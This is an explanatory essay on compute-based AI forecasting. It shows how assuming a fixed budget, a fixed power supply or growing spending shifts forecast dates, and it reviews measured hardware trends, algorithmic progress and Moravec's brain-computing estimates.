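# Compute per dollar, compute per watt or total spending: how the choice changes AI forecasts

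## How computing power becomes a date

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, by asking when developers will have enough computing power to build a system at that level. Today's AI models acquire most of their abilities in training, when computers adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. This work is measured by counting arithmetic steps, such as single multiplications, which are called floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

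The approach predates the current generation of AI systems. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built on it, argues that the success of deep learning has partly borne out the older compute-based predictions. It also cites the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which show that a model's performance improves regularly with the compute used to train it. Forecasters can therefore treat compute as a stand-in for ability. But two people who agree on how much compute a capability needs can still give dates more than a decade apart, because one assumes that the training budget (or the power supply) stays fixed and the other assumes that it grows.

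### The threshold and the trend

Most of these forecasts have the same basic structure as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks that report into two questions: how much compute the final training run of a transformative AI model would require, and how much compute a developer could afford in a given year. The required amount is the compute threshold, and the crossing date is the year when affordable compute reaches it.

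With steady growth the calculation takes one line. Let *T* be the threshold, *C* the training compute of the largest run today, and *g* the factor by which available compute grows each year. After *t* years the largest run uses *C* × *g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*T* / *C*) / ln(*g*)

Only the ratio of threshold to present compute matters, and the time needed grows with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase in the threshold adds the same number of years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to get from a date to an amount of compute. It reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year and that, if this continues until 2030, the largest models could train on roughly 3,000 times more compute (five years of 5× growth gives 3,125).

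Cotra spreads the threshold over a wide range of values to get a probability for each year, and lets growth level off over time. When *g* changes from year to year, the forecaster adds up the yearly values of ln(*g*) until the sum reaches ln(*T* / *C*). Crossing the threshold does not guarantee that the capability arrives. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that training at large scale is a hard engineering problem and that access to compute alone does not produce a powerful model.

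### Money and electricity

A training run costs money and draws power, so there are two ways to write the same quantity of compute:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

training compute = power × running time × FLOP per joule

Both are identities, true by definition. In the spending identity the dollars cancel. Data on chips usually come as FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, which is a speed per dollar, and a forecaster turns it into FLOP per dollar by multiplying by the seconds of useful work the hardware does before its owner retires it. If that working life and the share of peak speed that engineers achieve in practice stay the same, both figures grow at the same rate. In the power identity, a watt is one joule per second, so watts times seconds gives joules, and joules times FLOP per joule gives FLOP. (This is also why FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same number.)

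Since the factors multiply, so do their yearly growth rates, and a forecaster sets *g* by choosing which factors can grow. With a fixed budget, all progress has to come from compute per dollar. With a fixed power supply and runs of fixed length, it has to come from compute per watt. If neither budget nor power is fixed, the forecaster projects training compute itself, and the largest training budget grows along with the hardware.

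Compute per dollar and compute per watt are ratios, whereas total spending is the amount by which compute per dollar is multiplied to get the compute of a training run. A forecast based on total spending therefore still uses compute per dollar, and only drops the assumption that the budget is fixed.

The identities also tie the measures to each other. If training compute grows 5× a year, compute per watt grows 1.4× a year and runs stay the same length, power must grow about 3.6× a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses the power identity this way in work with EPRI, an electricity research institute. It divides the growth of compute by the growth of energy efficiency and of run length, and concludes that the largest training runs will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

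### A threshold 1,000 times today's largest run

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hypothetical capability that needs 1,000 times as much compute would take about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The factor of 1,000 keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate for any real capability. The wait for that much compute is ln(1,000) / ln(*g*), or about 6.9 / ln(*g*).

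| What stays fixed | What grows | Growth per year | Years to reach the threshold | Years added if the threshold is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | Compute per dollar | 1.49× | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| Power and running time | Compute per watt | 1.4× | 20.5 | 6.8 |
| Neither | Training compute | 5× | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The threshold and starting point are the same in all three rows. From late 2026, compute reaches the threshold in early 2031 if the budget keeps growing as it has, in 2044 if the budget stays fixed, and in 2047 if electrical power stays fixed.

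The gap remains after allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates. For compute per dollar, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% growth a year, which makes the fixed-budget wait 14 to 22 years. Its interval for training compute, 4× to 6× a year, gives 3.9 to 5.0 years. The power row is the least certain. Its rate of 1.4× a year is for leading AI chips. For the broader set of chips used in machine learning, Epoch AI finds 1.26×, which makes the wait 30 years.

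The last column of the table helps explain disagreements between forecasters. Nobody knows how much computing power a capability that does not yet exist will require, and estimates can differ by many powers of ten. On a fixed budget, each power of ten adds almost six years to the forecast. If computing power grows 5× a year, each adds seventeen months, so forecasters who disagree widely about the requirement can still arrive at similar dates.

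### Do the measured rates fit together?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth rates for all three terms of the spending identity. Each year, training compute for frontier language models grows 5×, training costs grow 3.5×, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2×, close to the 5× measured directly. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and the rest from cheaper computing.

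The match is slightly closer than the data justify. The compute figure covers the years since 2020 and the chip figure only those since 2023, while the dashboard gives no period for training costs. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The same check would have given 3.7× with the earlier rate. The chip figure is also an average over all AI chips sold in a quarter, which may differ from the chips used in the largest training runs. The identity holds regardless. The check tests whether three separately measured trends describe the same runs, and they roughly do.

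The power identity is also consistent with measured growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, power for frontier training grows 2.2× a year, the efficiency of leading chips 1.4× and the length of runs 1.26× to 1.5×. Multiplying these rates gives 3.9× to 4.6× a year, compared with a measured 4× to 5× for compute.

Running time deserves particular attention because it cannot grow for long. In Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018, developers multiplied training time by about 1.5 each year, the number of chips by 1.7 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. Frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing took its place, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about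 3.6×, and the wait in the example would lengthen from 4.3 years to 5.4. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then need both more money and more power.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

The threshold, held fixed so far, falls in practice because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. This yearly fall is called algorithmic progress, although the term also covers better training data. Pilz and colleagues describe the path from investment to performance as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a compute budget *b* = *f*_h(*i*), and algorithms turn that budget into performance *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Both functions improve over time.

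OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, roughly splits this reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines and 8 from better data. The post presents these figures as a plausibility check rather than a measurement.

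Forecasters usually account for algorithmic progress by keeping the threshold fixed and counting effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. If algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year, effective compute reaches the threshold in ln(*T* / *C*) / ln(*g* × *a*) years, where *T* is the compute required with base-year methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10×. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years.

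Applied to the example, the adjustment has a surprising effect:

| What stays fixed | No algorithmic progress | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | 17.3 years | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Power and running time | 20.5 years | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Neither | 4.3 years | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If algorithmic progress runs at 3× a year, the thirteen-year gap between a fixed and a growing budget shrinks to two years. The choice between dollars, watts and total spending would then matter much less than the rate of algorithmic progress, which is poorly known. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, guesses about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and warns that the number might change from one day to the next. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large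 Language Model Development?* (2026) is at the low end. It finds that, for models without extended reasoning, the compute of frontier models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5.

The upper rows of the table also assume, by multiplying *g* by *a*, that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute stopped growing, and there is evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of language model at several sizes and compared how much compute each needed. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with scale. Ho quotes a 6.3-fold saving at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. Two such scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a later correction to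 the balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains (in logarithms) that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for their whole set of innovations. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from two ideas that saved more compute as budgets rose, and a developer on a frozen budget would not get those growing savings.

The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and the 88% depends on extrapolating from there to 10^23, so it is uncertain. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. But algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the compute available for experiments, so a slowdown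 in hardware slows the algorithms too. Both arguments for a link between compute and algorithmic progress imply that the fixed-budget and fixed-power waits in the table are probably too short, because those waits assume a rate of algorithmic progress that researchers measured while compute was growing several-fold a year.

Double-counting can also shorten the waits. If a new chip supports lower-precision arithmetic and engineers adapt their training methods to use it, a forecast may count the saving twice, as compute per dollar and as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some of the high estimates from industry may contain errors of this kind.

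### Training a model and running it

Everything above concerns the compute used to train a model, which the developer pays for once. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more compute each time someone uses it. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits about equally between training, research experiments and running models, so the largest training run uses only part of the industry's compute.

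Training compute and inference compute have separate efficiency trends, but writers often cite figures for one in arguments about the other. In one case, the 3× a year that some writers quote for algorithmic progress comes from the falling cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes that fall mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper to use, but it does much less to bring forward the first model with that ability, because someone must train the large model first.

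The crossing-date formula also works for running costs if a price replaces the threshold. Genewein and colleagues assume that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by at least 4× a year, even if budgets don't grow. At 4× a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The two are not fully separate, because a developer can also buy performance when a model is used. Letting a model work longer on a problem improves its answers, so a system may show an ability before any training run reaches the threshold that a forecaster set for that ability, though each answer would be expensive.

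The meaning of "effective compute" also depends on this distinction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term to mean the stock of chips multiplied by the research work that AI can do per unit of compute, measured in units of human researchers. More effective compute means more automated researchers working at once, but it does not let any of them do a task they could not do before. In the model, that depends on a separate variable, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all.

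## Compute per dollar and forecasts that fix the budget

A forecast with a fixed budget depends on how fast compute per dollar grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. At 26% a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 30 years, and at 69% it takes 13. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, so the choice of data series changes the forecast date even when assumptions about what AI requires stay the same.

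### What a dollar of hardware buys

Nvidia's B200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used to train most large AI models. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of storing AI-generated content, gives the B200's price as $40,000 and its speed as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar. This result depends on which price and which speed are used.

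A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits (zeros and ones) it uses to store each number. Epoch AI reports that AI developers have been moving to shorter formats, which are less precise but take less computing. The figure of 2,250 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), so the same B200 should perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A data series that rates each chip at the shortest format it supports therefore gains an extra doubling whenever a new, shorter format comes out.

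*To Store or To Regenerate?* fits both kinds of series to one dataset and finds that the price of 16-bit computing falls 30% a year, while the price of computing at each chip's lowest precision falls 41%. These declines equal annual rises in compute per dollar of 43% (1 / 0.7 = 1.43) and 69%. Using the rate of price decline as the growth rate of compute per dollar therefore makes the forecast wait too long. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to series that mix formats because chips cannot lower precision indefinitely. The move from 16 bits to 4 gives a one-time gain of two doublings.

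At the other extreme, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every chip's speed on 32-bit numbers, which leaves out the speed that modern training gains from shorter numbers. In a chart that Ponce built from Epoch AI data, the best performance per dollar rises from about 500 million FLOP/s for a 2008 graphics card to over 50 billion for a 2022 one, roughly 39% a year. Epoch AI's current series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths.

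Price involves just as many choices. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an analysis of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, counts each model once, regardless of sales. Across all the models, compute per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. The rate was 40% for the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning and 26% for the best-value models of each month. Two years later, Epoch AI's updated figure was around 30% (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). Epoch AI's latest figure, 49%, weights 24 AI chips by how much buyers spent on each.

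In its older analysis, Epoch AI called a doubling time of less than two years for compute per dollar implausible, but it now estimates 1.7 years. The new series uses different chips, number formats and prices, so the change is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

Chip prices include the seller's profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a gross margin of about 80% on the chip. If Nvidia sold it at cost, compute per dollar would rise fivefold with no change in technology, about as much as in four years of growth at 49% a year. Margins also distort comparisons between companies. Google and Amazon did not sell their own AI chips during the period, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much compute per dollar in late 2025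 as Nvidia's older H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much as the H100.

A change in margins can also look like technical progress. TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000* cites estimates by the investment firm Raymond James that an H100 costs $3,320 to make and a B200 more than $6,000. Epoch AI puts the H100's price in 2023 at $30,000. At the same ratio of price to production cost, a B200 would have sold for over $54,000, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the Blackwell generation. If these estimates are right, part of Blackwell's gain in compute per dollar came from a lower margin.

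The price of a chip also leaves out servers, networks and buildings, which add substantial costs, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns. An older Epoch AI comparison included some of these costs by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Even whole servers make up only 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Suppose that servers make up 60% of costs and improve by 49% a year per dollar. The other 40%, which includes buildings, cooling and electricity, scales with power, so these costs fall per unit of computing as chips do more computing per watt. If compute per watt grows 1.4× a year, total compute per dollar grows about 45% in the first year. Assuming that these other costs stay the same for each unit of computing is too pessimistic, and gives growth of only 25%, since 0.6 / 1.49 + 0.4 = 0.80.

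Inflation matters less over short periods than over decades. Epoch AI finds 49% growth in compute per dollar after adjusting for consumer prices and 45% in current dollars. The adjusted rate is higher because inflation makes older chips more expensive in today's money. US consumer prices have about doubled since 1998, so a budget of $1,000 in 1998 dollars is roughly $2,000 now.

| Series | Chips counted | Number format | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
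|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older series | 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 8.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Fastest Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 37% | 7.2 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-center GPUs | 16-bit | 43% | 6.5 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-center GPUs | Shortest each chip supports | 69% | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, current series | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for length | 49% | 5.8 |

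The 37% and 49% figures are closer than they look. Del Sozzo and colleagues follow the fastest Nvidia data-center GPU of each year. Its 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year and its launch price 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew 37% (1.687 / 1.227 = 1.37). The fastest chip is often poor value, and its price rose almost twice as fast as the average for Nvidia's data-center range. For the whole range, the doubling times in the same paper imply growth of about 41% a year. Those prices are in current dollars, so adjusting for inflation would add two or three points. Both 37% and 49% fall inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For a forecast that runs over decades, anything from 37% to 49% is defensible, but 69% is not, because it assumes that number formats can keep getting shorter.

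### Why the gains come in jumps

A chip's price changes little once it is on the market. Epoch AI measures compute per dollar on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. On this scale, the H100 rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 almost three years later, and inflation accounts for some of that gain.

The average rises mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips scored 1.72 when they entered the sales data in late 2024, compared with 0.90 for the H100. Blackwell accounted for 20% of spending that quarter and 79% a year later. As a result, chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2024, compared with a 23% gain the year before.

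A rate fitted to three years that include one such switch could easily mislead, but a longer comparison gives the same result here. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as much computing. Epoch AI calculates that this is 37 times as much computing per dollar, or growth of 49% a year over nine years.

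The next jump comes with Nvidia's Rubin generation. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin performs about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second as the GB200, a Blackwell chip. How much this raises compute per dollar depends on what Nvidia charges. A forecast for the next two or three years should therefore use release dates and prices rather than an average rate of improvement, although the jumps mostly even out over twenty years.

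### Moravec's $1,000 brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the falling price of computing to forecast when human-like machines would arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program and is roughly comparable to a FLOP.

The argument starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

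The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina does, the whole brain does the equivalent of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked this estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would have taken about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This supports the estimate only weakly, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a fraction ten times larger or smaller would have been hard to rule out.

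The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade. But he saw no reason to use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available and physicists needed the computer. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than people, and set a limit of roughly $1,000 for the computer inside each one.

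The final premise is that the price trend continues. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so the threshold was 100 million times higher, or 26.6 doublings away. Doubling every 18 months would reach it in 2030, and doubling every 12 months would reach it around 2017. Moravec predicted that it would be reached in the 2020s.

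### What the budget does to the date

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a human-like computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. If the trend in compute per dollar continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both forecasts use the same threshold and trend, so the twenty-year gap comes entirely from the budget.

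The gap follows from the crossing-date formula. If a dollar buys an amount *p* of compute today, the wait for a budget *B* is *t* = ln(*T* / (*B* × *p*)) / ln(*g*), where *g* is now the yearly growth factor of compute per dollar. (*T* is in operations per second here, because Moravec asked what it takes to run a mind rather than to train one.) Subtracting this time for a large budget *B*₁ from the time for a small budget *B*₂ leaves

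gap = ln(*B*₁ / *B*₂) / ln(*g*) = log₂(*B*₁ / *B*₂) × doubling time

Moravec's larger budget is 10,000 times the smaller one. Compute per dollar must double 13.3 times to grow by that factor, which takes 20 years at 18 months per doubling. It takes 23 years at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, and 29 years at 37%. Neither *T* nor *p* appears in the result, so better neuroscience cannot narrow the gap between the two forecast dates.

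Another forecast seems at first to show the same effect. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) reproduces dates from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulating a human brain on a computer. The roadmap estimates the computing needed at several levels of detail and gives two dates for each, based on the trends in ordinary computers and in supercomputers. Modeling which neurons fire and when takes 10^18 FLOP/s, which gives 2042 for ordinary computers and 2019 for supercomputers. Adding the electrical behavior inside neurons raises the requirement to 10^22 FLOP/s and moves the dates to 2068 and 2033. Adding their chemistry raises it to 10^25 FLOP/s and moves the dates to 2087 and 2044.

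Grace reads all six as dates for a $1 million project. The gaps are 23, 35 and 43 years. A difference in budget alone would make them equal, so the two trends must grow at different rates. The dates imply that ordinary computing improves about 1.4× a year and supercomputing about 1.9×. The second rate is faster than any measured growth in compute per dollar in the table above. A likely reason is that record supercomputers became larger and more expensive as well as more efficient. If so, the earlier dates depend on a growing budget.

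### Would anyone pay more than $1,000?

Grace, writing for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, compared Moravec's $1,000 budget with wages. A $1,000 computer that lasts about three years and does useful work for 40 hours a week costs $0.16 per working hour. Human labor costs hundreds of times as much. A machine that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth far more than $1,000, and Grace expected someone to build one by the time the cost fell to about $1 million, if not sooner.

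The exact figure depends on working hours. At $50 an hour, three years of 40-hour weeks come to $312,000, and a machine that worked around the clock would be worth $1.3 million. The $1,000 limit is therefore too strict by a factor of about 300 to 1,300. Raising it to $1 million brings the date forward by ten doublings, or 15 years at Moravec's doubling time of 18 months.

Moravec had reason to doubt that anyone would pay, because AI programs had run on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while researchers bought ever cheaper machines. But he also described how manufacturers could train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, then copy the result into every robot. The cost of the large computer would be spread over all the copies, so the $1,000 limit would apply only to the computer inside each robot.

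Correcting the budget makes Moravec's forecast less accurate. It moves the predicted date 15 years earlier, from the 2020s to between 2005 and 2014. Grace calculated that hardware of the power Moravec specified cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Human-level AI did not follow. Either the brain does much more computing than Moravec thought, or the cost of hardware was not the main obstacle. The error was harder to see under the original budget, which was too strict and so made the predicted date later.

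### When the threshold depends on knowledge

The error may lie in treating the threshold as a fixed number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, makes this objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec who predicts human-level AI around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to build minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. A graph of computing power shows only the first, and he thinks that not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction.

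In the formula, *T* becomes *T*(*K*), the computing that builders with knowledge *K* need. Moravec's estimate is one value of *T*(*K*), for programs efficient enough to imitate whole groups of neurons at once. The computing needed could start far above his estimate, when nobody knows how to write such programs, and could later fall below it.

Yudkowsky is confident that the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities can fall below the brain's own. One reason is that a single fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones running in parallel, but the reverse isn't always possible because some calculations have to happen in order. Neurons are slow, so the brain may use enormous numbers of parallel operations for tasks that a fast chip could do in fewer steps. Another argument is based on how much energy the brain uses.

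The imaginary Moravec can reply that an error of a factor of ten in each of two figures would shift the date by only about seven years. This is a good reply for errors of a known and limited size, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. At 49% growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes 11.5 years. But the estimates that Grace collected run from 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure converted from MIPS, to 10^25. At the same growth rate, that range spans 66 years, and it covers only uncertainty about the brain's computing, not about knowledge.

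Part of the dispute is over what Moravec predicted. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the 2010 date an uncharitable reading of *Mind Children* and generally sided with the writer Gwern Branwen. The passage behind the date gives a range, from before 2010 for a supercomputer to 2030 for a personal computer. These dates are for the hardware that a human-like machine would require, and having the hardware doesn't guarantee that someone will build the machine. Elsewhere, the book describes machines that surpass people in every important way about 50 years ahead, in the late 2030s.

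The text better supports Christiano's reading, and the 2010 date is not Moravec's. Yudkowsky's main objection still stands, though. A hardware date is a firm precondition only if nobody can build the machine with less computing power, and Yudkowsky argues that a skilled enough builder could.

Grace takes a position between the two. If hardware matters at all, human-level AI is more likely to arrive around the time enough hardware becomes affordable, even if software determines the exact year. If that time passes without human-level AI, this is evidence that hardware was not decisive. By 2015 this had happened for Moravec's threshold, but the hardware required by the higher estimates was not yet affordable.

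Advances in knowledge have reduced the computing that AI needs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, far faster than the price of hardware. A forecast that fixes both the budget and the amount of computing required leaves out most of that fall.

### What $1,000 buys in 2026

At the B200's price, $1,000 buys 56 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 88 trillion FLOP/s for $1,000 at 16 bits per number. Google's TPU v6e provides about 225 trillion FLOP/s for $1,000, at a price near what Google pays for it. These are peak speeds of bare chips, and real programs run slower.

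All three figures exceed the 10 trillion operations that Moravec expected $1,000 to buy by 2030. They also exceed the 1998 threshold of 100 million MIPS, if Grace's conversion of it to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s is right. In Ponce's chart, a 2022 graphics card already exceeded the 10 trillion figure, with over 50 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s for $1,000.

So the price trend held up on average, but doubling times did not keep shrinking as Moravec had expected. In a 2009 article that Grace quotes, Moravec wrote that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, put a home computer at 10,000 MIPS, and estimated that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. GPUs closed it sooner by performing a narrower range of calculations in much greater numbers. Moravec had accepted this kind of substitution for Deep Blue, counting its chess chips as 3 million MIPS although the machine could run general programs at only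 about 1,000 MIPS.

Higher estimates of the brain's computing change the result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate in *The Singularity Is Near* is 10^16 calculations per second, a figure Grace treats as equal to 10^16 FLOP/s. The table uses Epoch AI's average price at the end of 2025 and assumes that compute per dollar keeps growing 49% a year.

| Estimate of the brain's computing | FLOP/s | Cost in AI chips, end of 2025 | Year $1,000 buys it | Year $1 million buys it |
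|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $340 | Already | Already |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $114,000 | 2037 | Already |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neuron firing | 10^18 | $11 million | 2049 | 2032 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | $114 billion | 2072 | 2055 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10^25 | $114 trillion | 2089 | 2072 |

The later dates depend on six decades of steady growth, so they deserve little trust. The nearer ones can be used to check the 2008 roadmap, which projected that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2042 on its ordinary-computer trend and in 2019 on its supercomputer trend. A million dollars bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, so the supercomputer trend was too fast. At current growth, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s ten years earlier than the ordinary-computer trend projected. Part of that ten-year difference comes from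 counting 16-bit operations on specialized chips.

Moravec also set a memory requirement, which forecasts based on FLOP/s leave out. Counting one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections between neurons gives 100 terabytes. That figure also fits a ratio Moravec saw throughout the history of computing, about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so $1,000 worth of one has less than 5 gigabytes. Reaching 100 terabytes would take 521 B200s, which would cost about $21 million.

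Ordinary computer memory is cheaper, but it would have to cost one cent per gigabyte to fit the budget. Hard disks would hold the data for $2,000, at the $20 per terabyte that *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives for 2025, but they are far too slow for a machine that, by Moravec's rule, should run through its whole memory in about a second. The price trend does not help much either, since Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory capacity per dollar in the fastest Nvidia GPUs has grown only 5.8% a year.

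## Compute per watt and the comparison with the brain

A forecaster who assumes a fixed power supply instead of a fixed budget can use compute per watt, which does not depend on Nvidia's profit margin or on inflation. Physics limits how high compute per watt can go. It also allows a direct comparison with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. One argument about when machines will match people is based on that comparison.

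### Peak, achieved and whole-facility efficiency

Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 lists a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and a power rating of 700 watts. Dividing the speed by the power gives a peak efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

Achieved efficiency is calculated from the speed and power measured while the hardware does a real task. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) describes two such measurements. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by FLOP/s per watt on LINPACK, a standard test. Since about 2022, companies have also been able to report their energy use on the MLPerf benchmark's standard training tasks.

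Chips achieve less than their peak efficiency partly because they spend energy on moving numbers as well as on arithmetic. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading a single bit from main memory uses about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, so a program comes close to peak efficiency only if it uses each number many times after reading it. For this reason, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that peak operations per watt do not predict the energy used to run a model for real users.

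Whole-facility efficiency also includes the power that never reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of a server multiply the chips' power by 1.53, networking and other computer equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The whole facility therefore uses 2.44 times as much power as the chips, which account for about 40% of the total. The estimate is based mainly on Nvidia's designs for its GB200 systems, and the ratio varies between real buildings.

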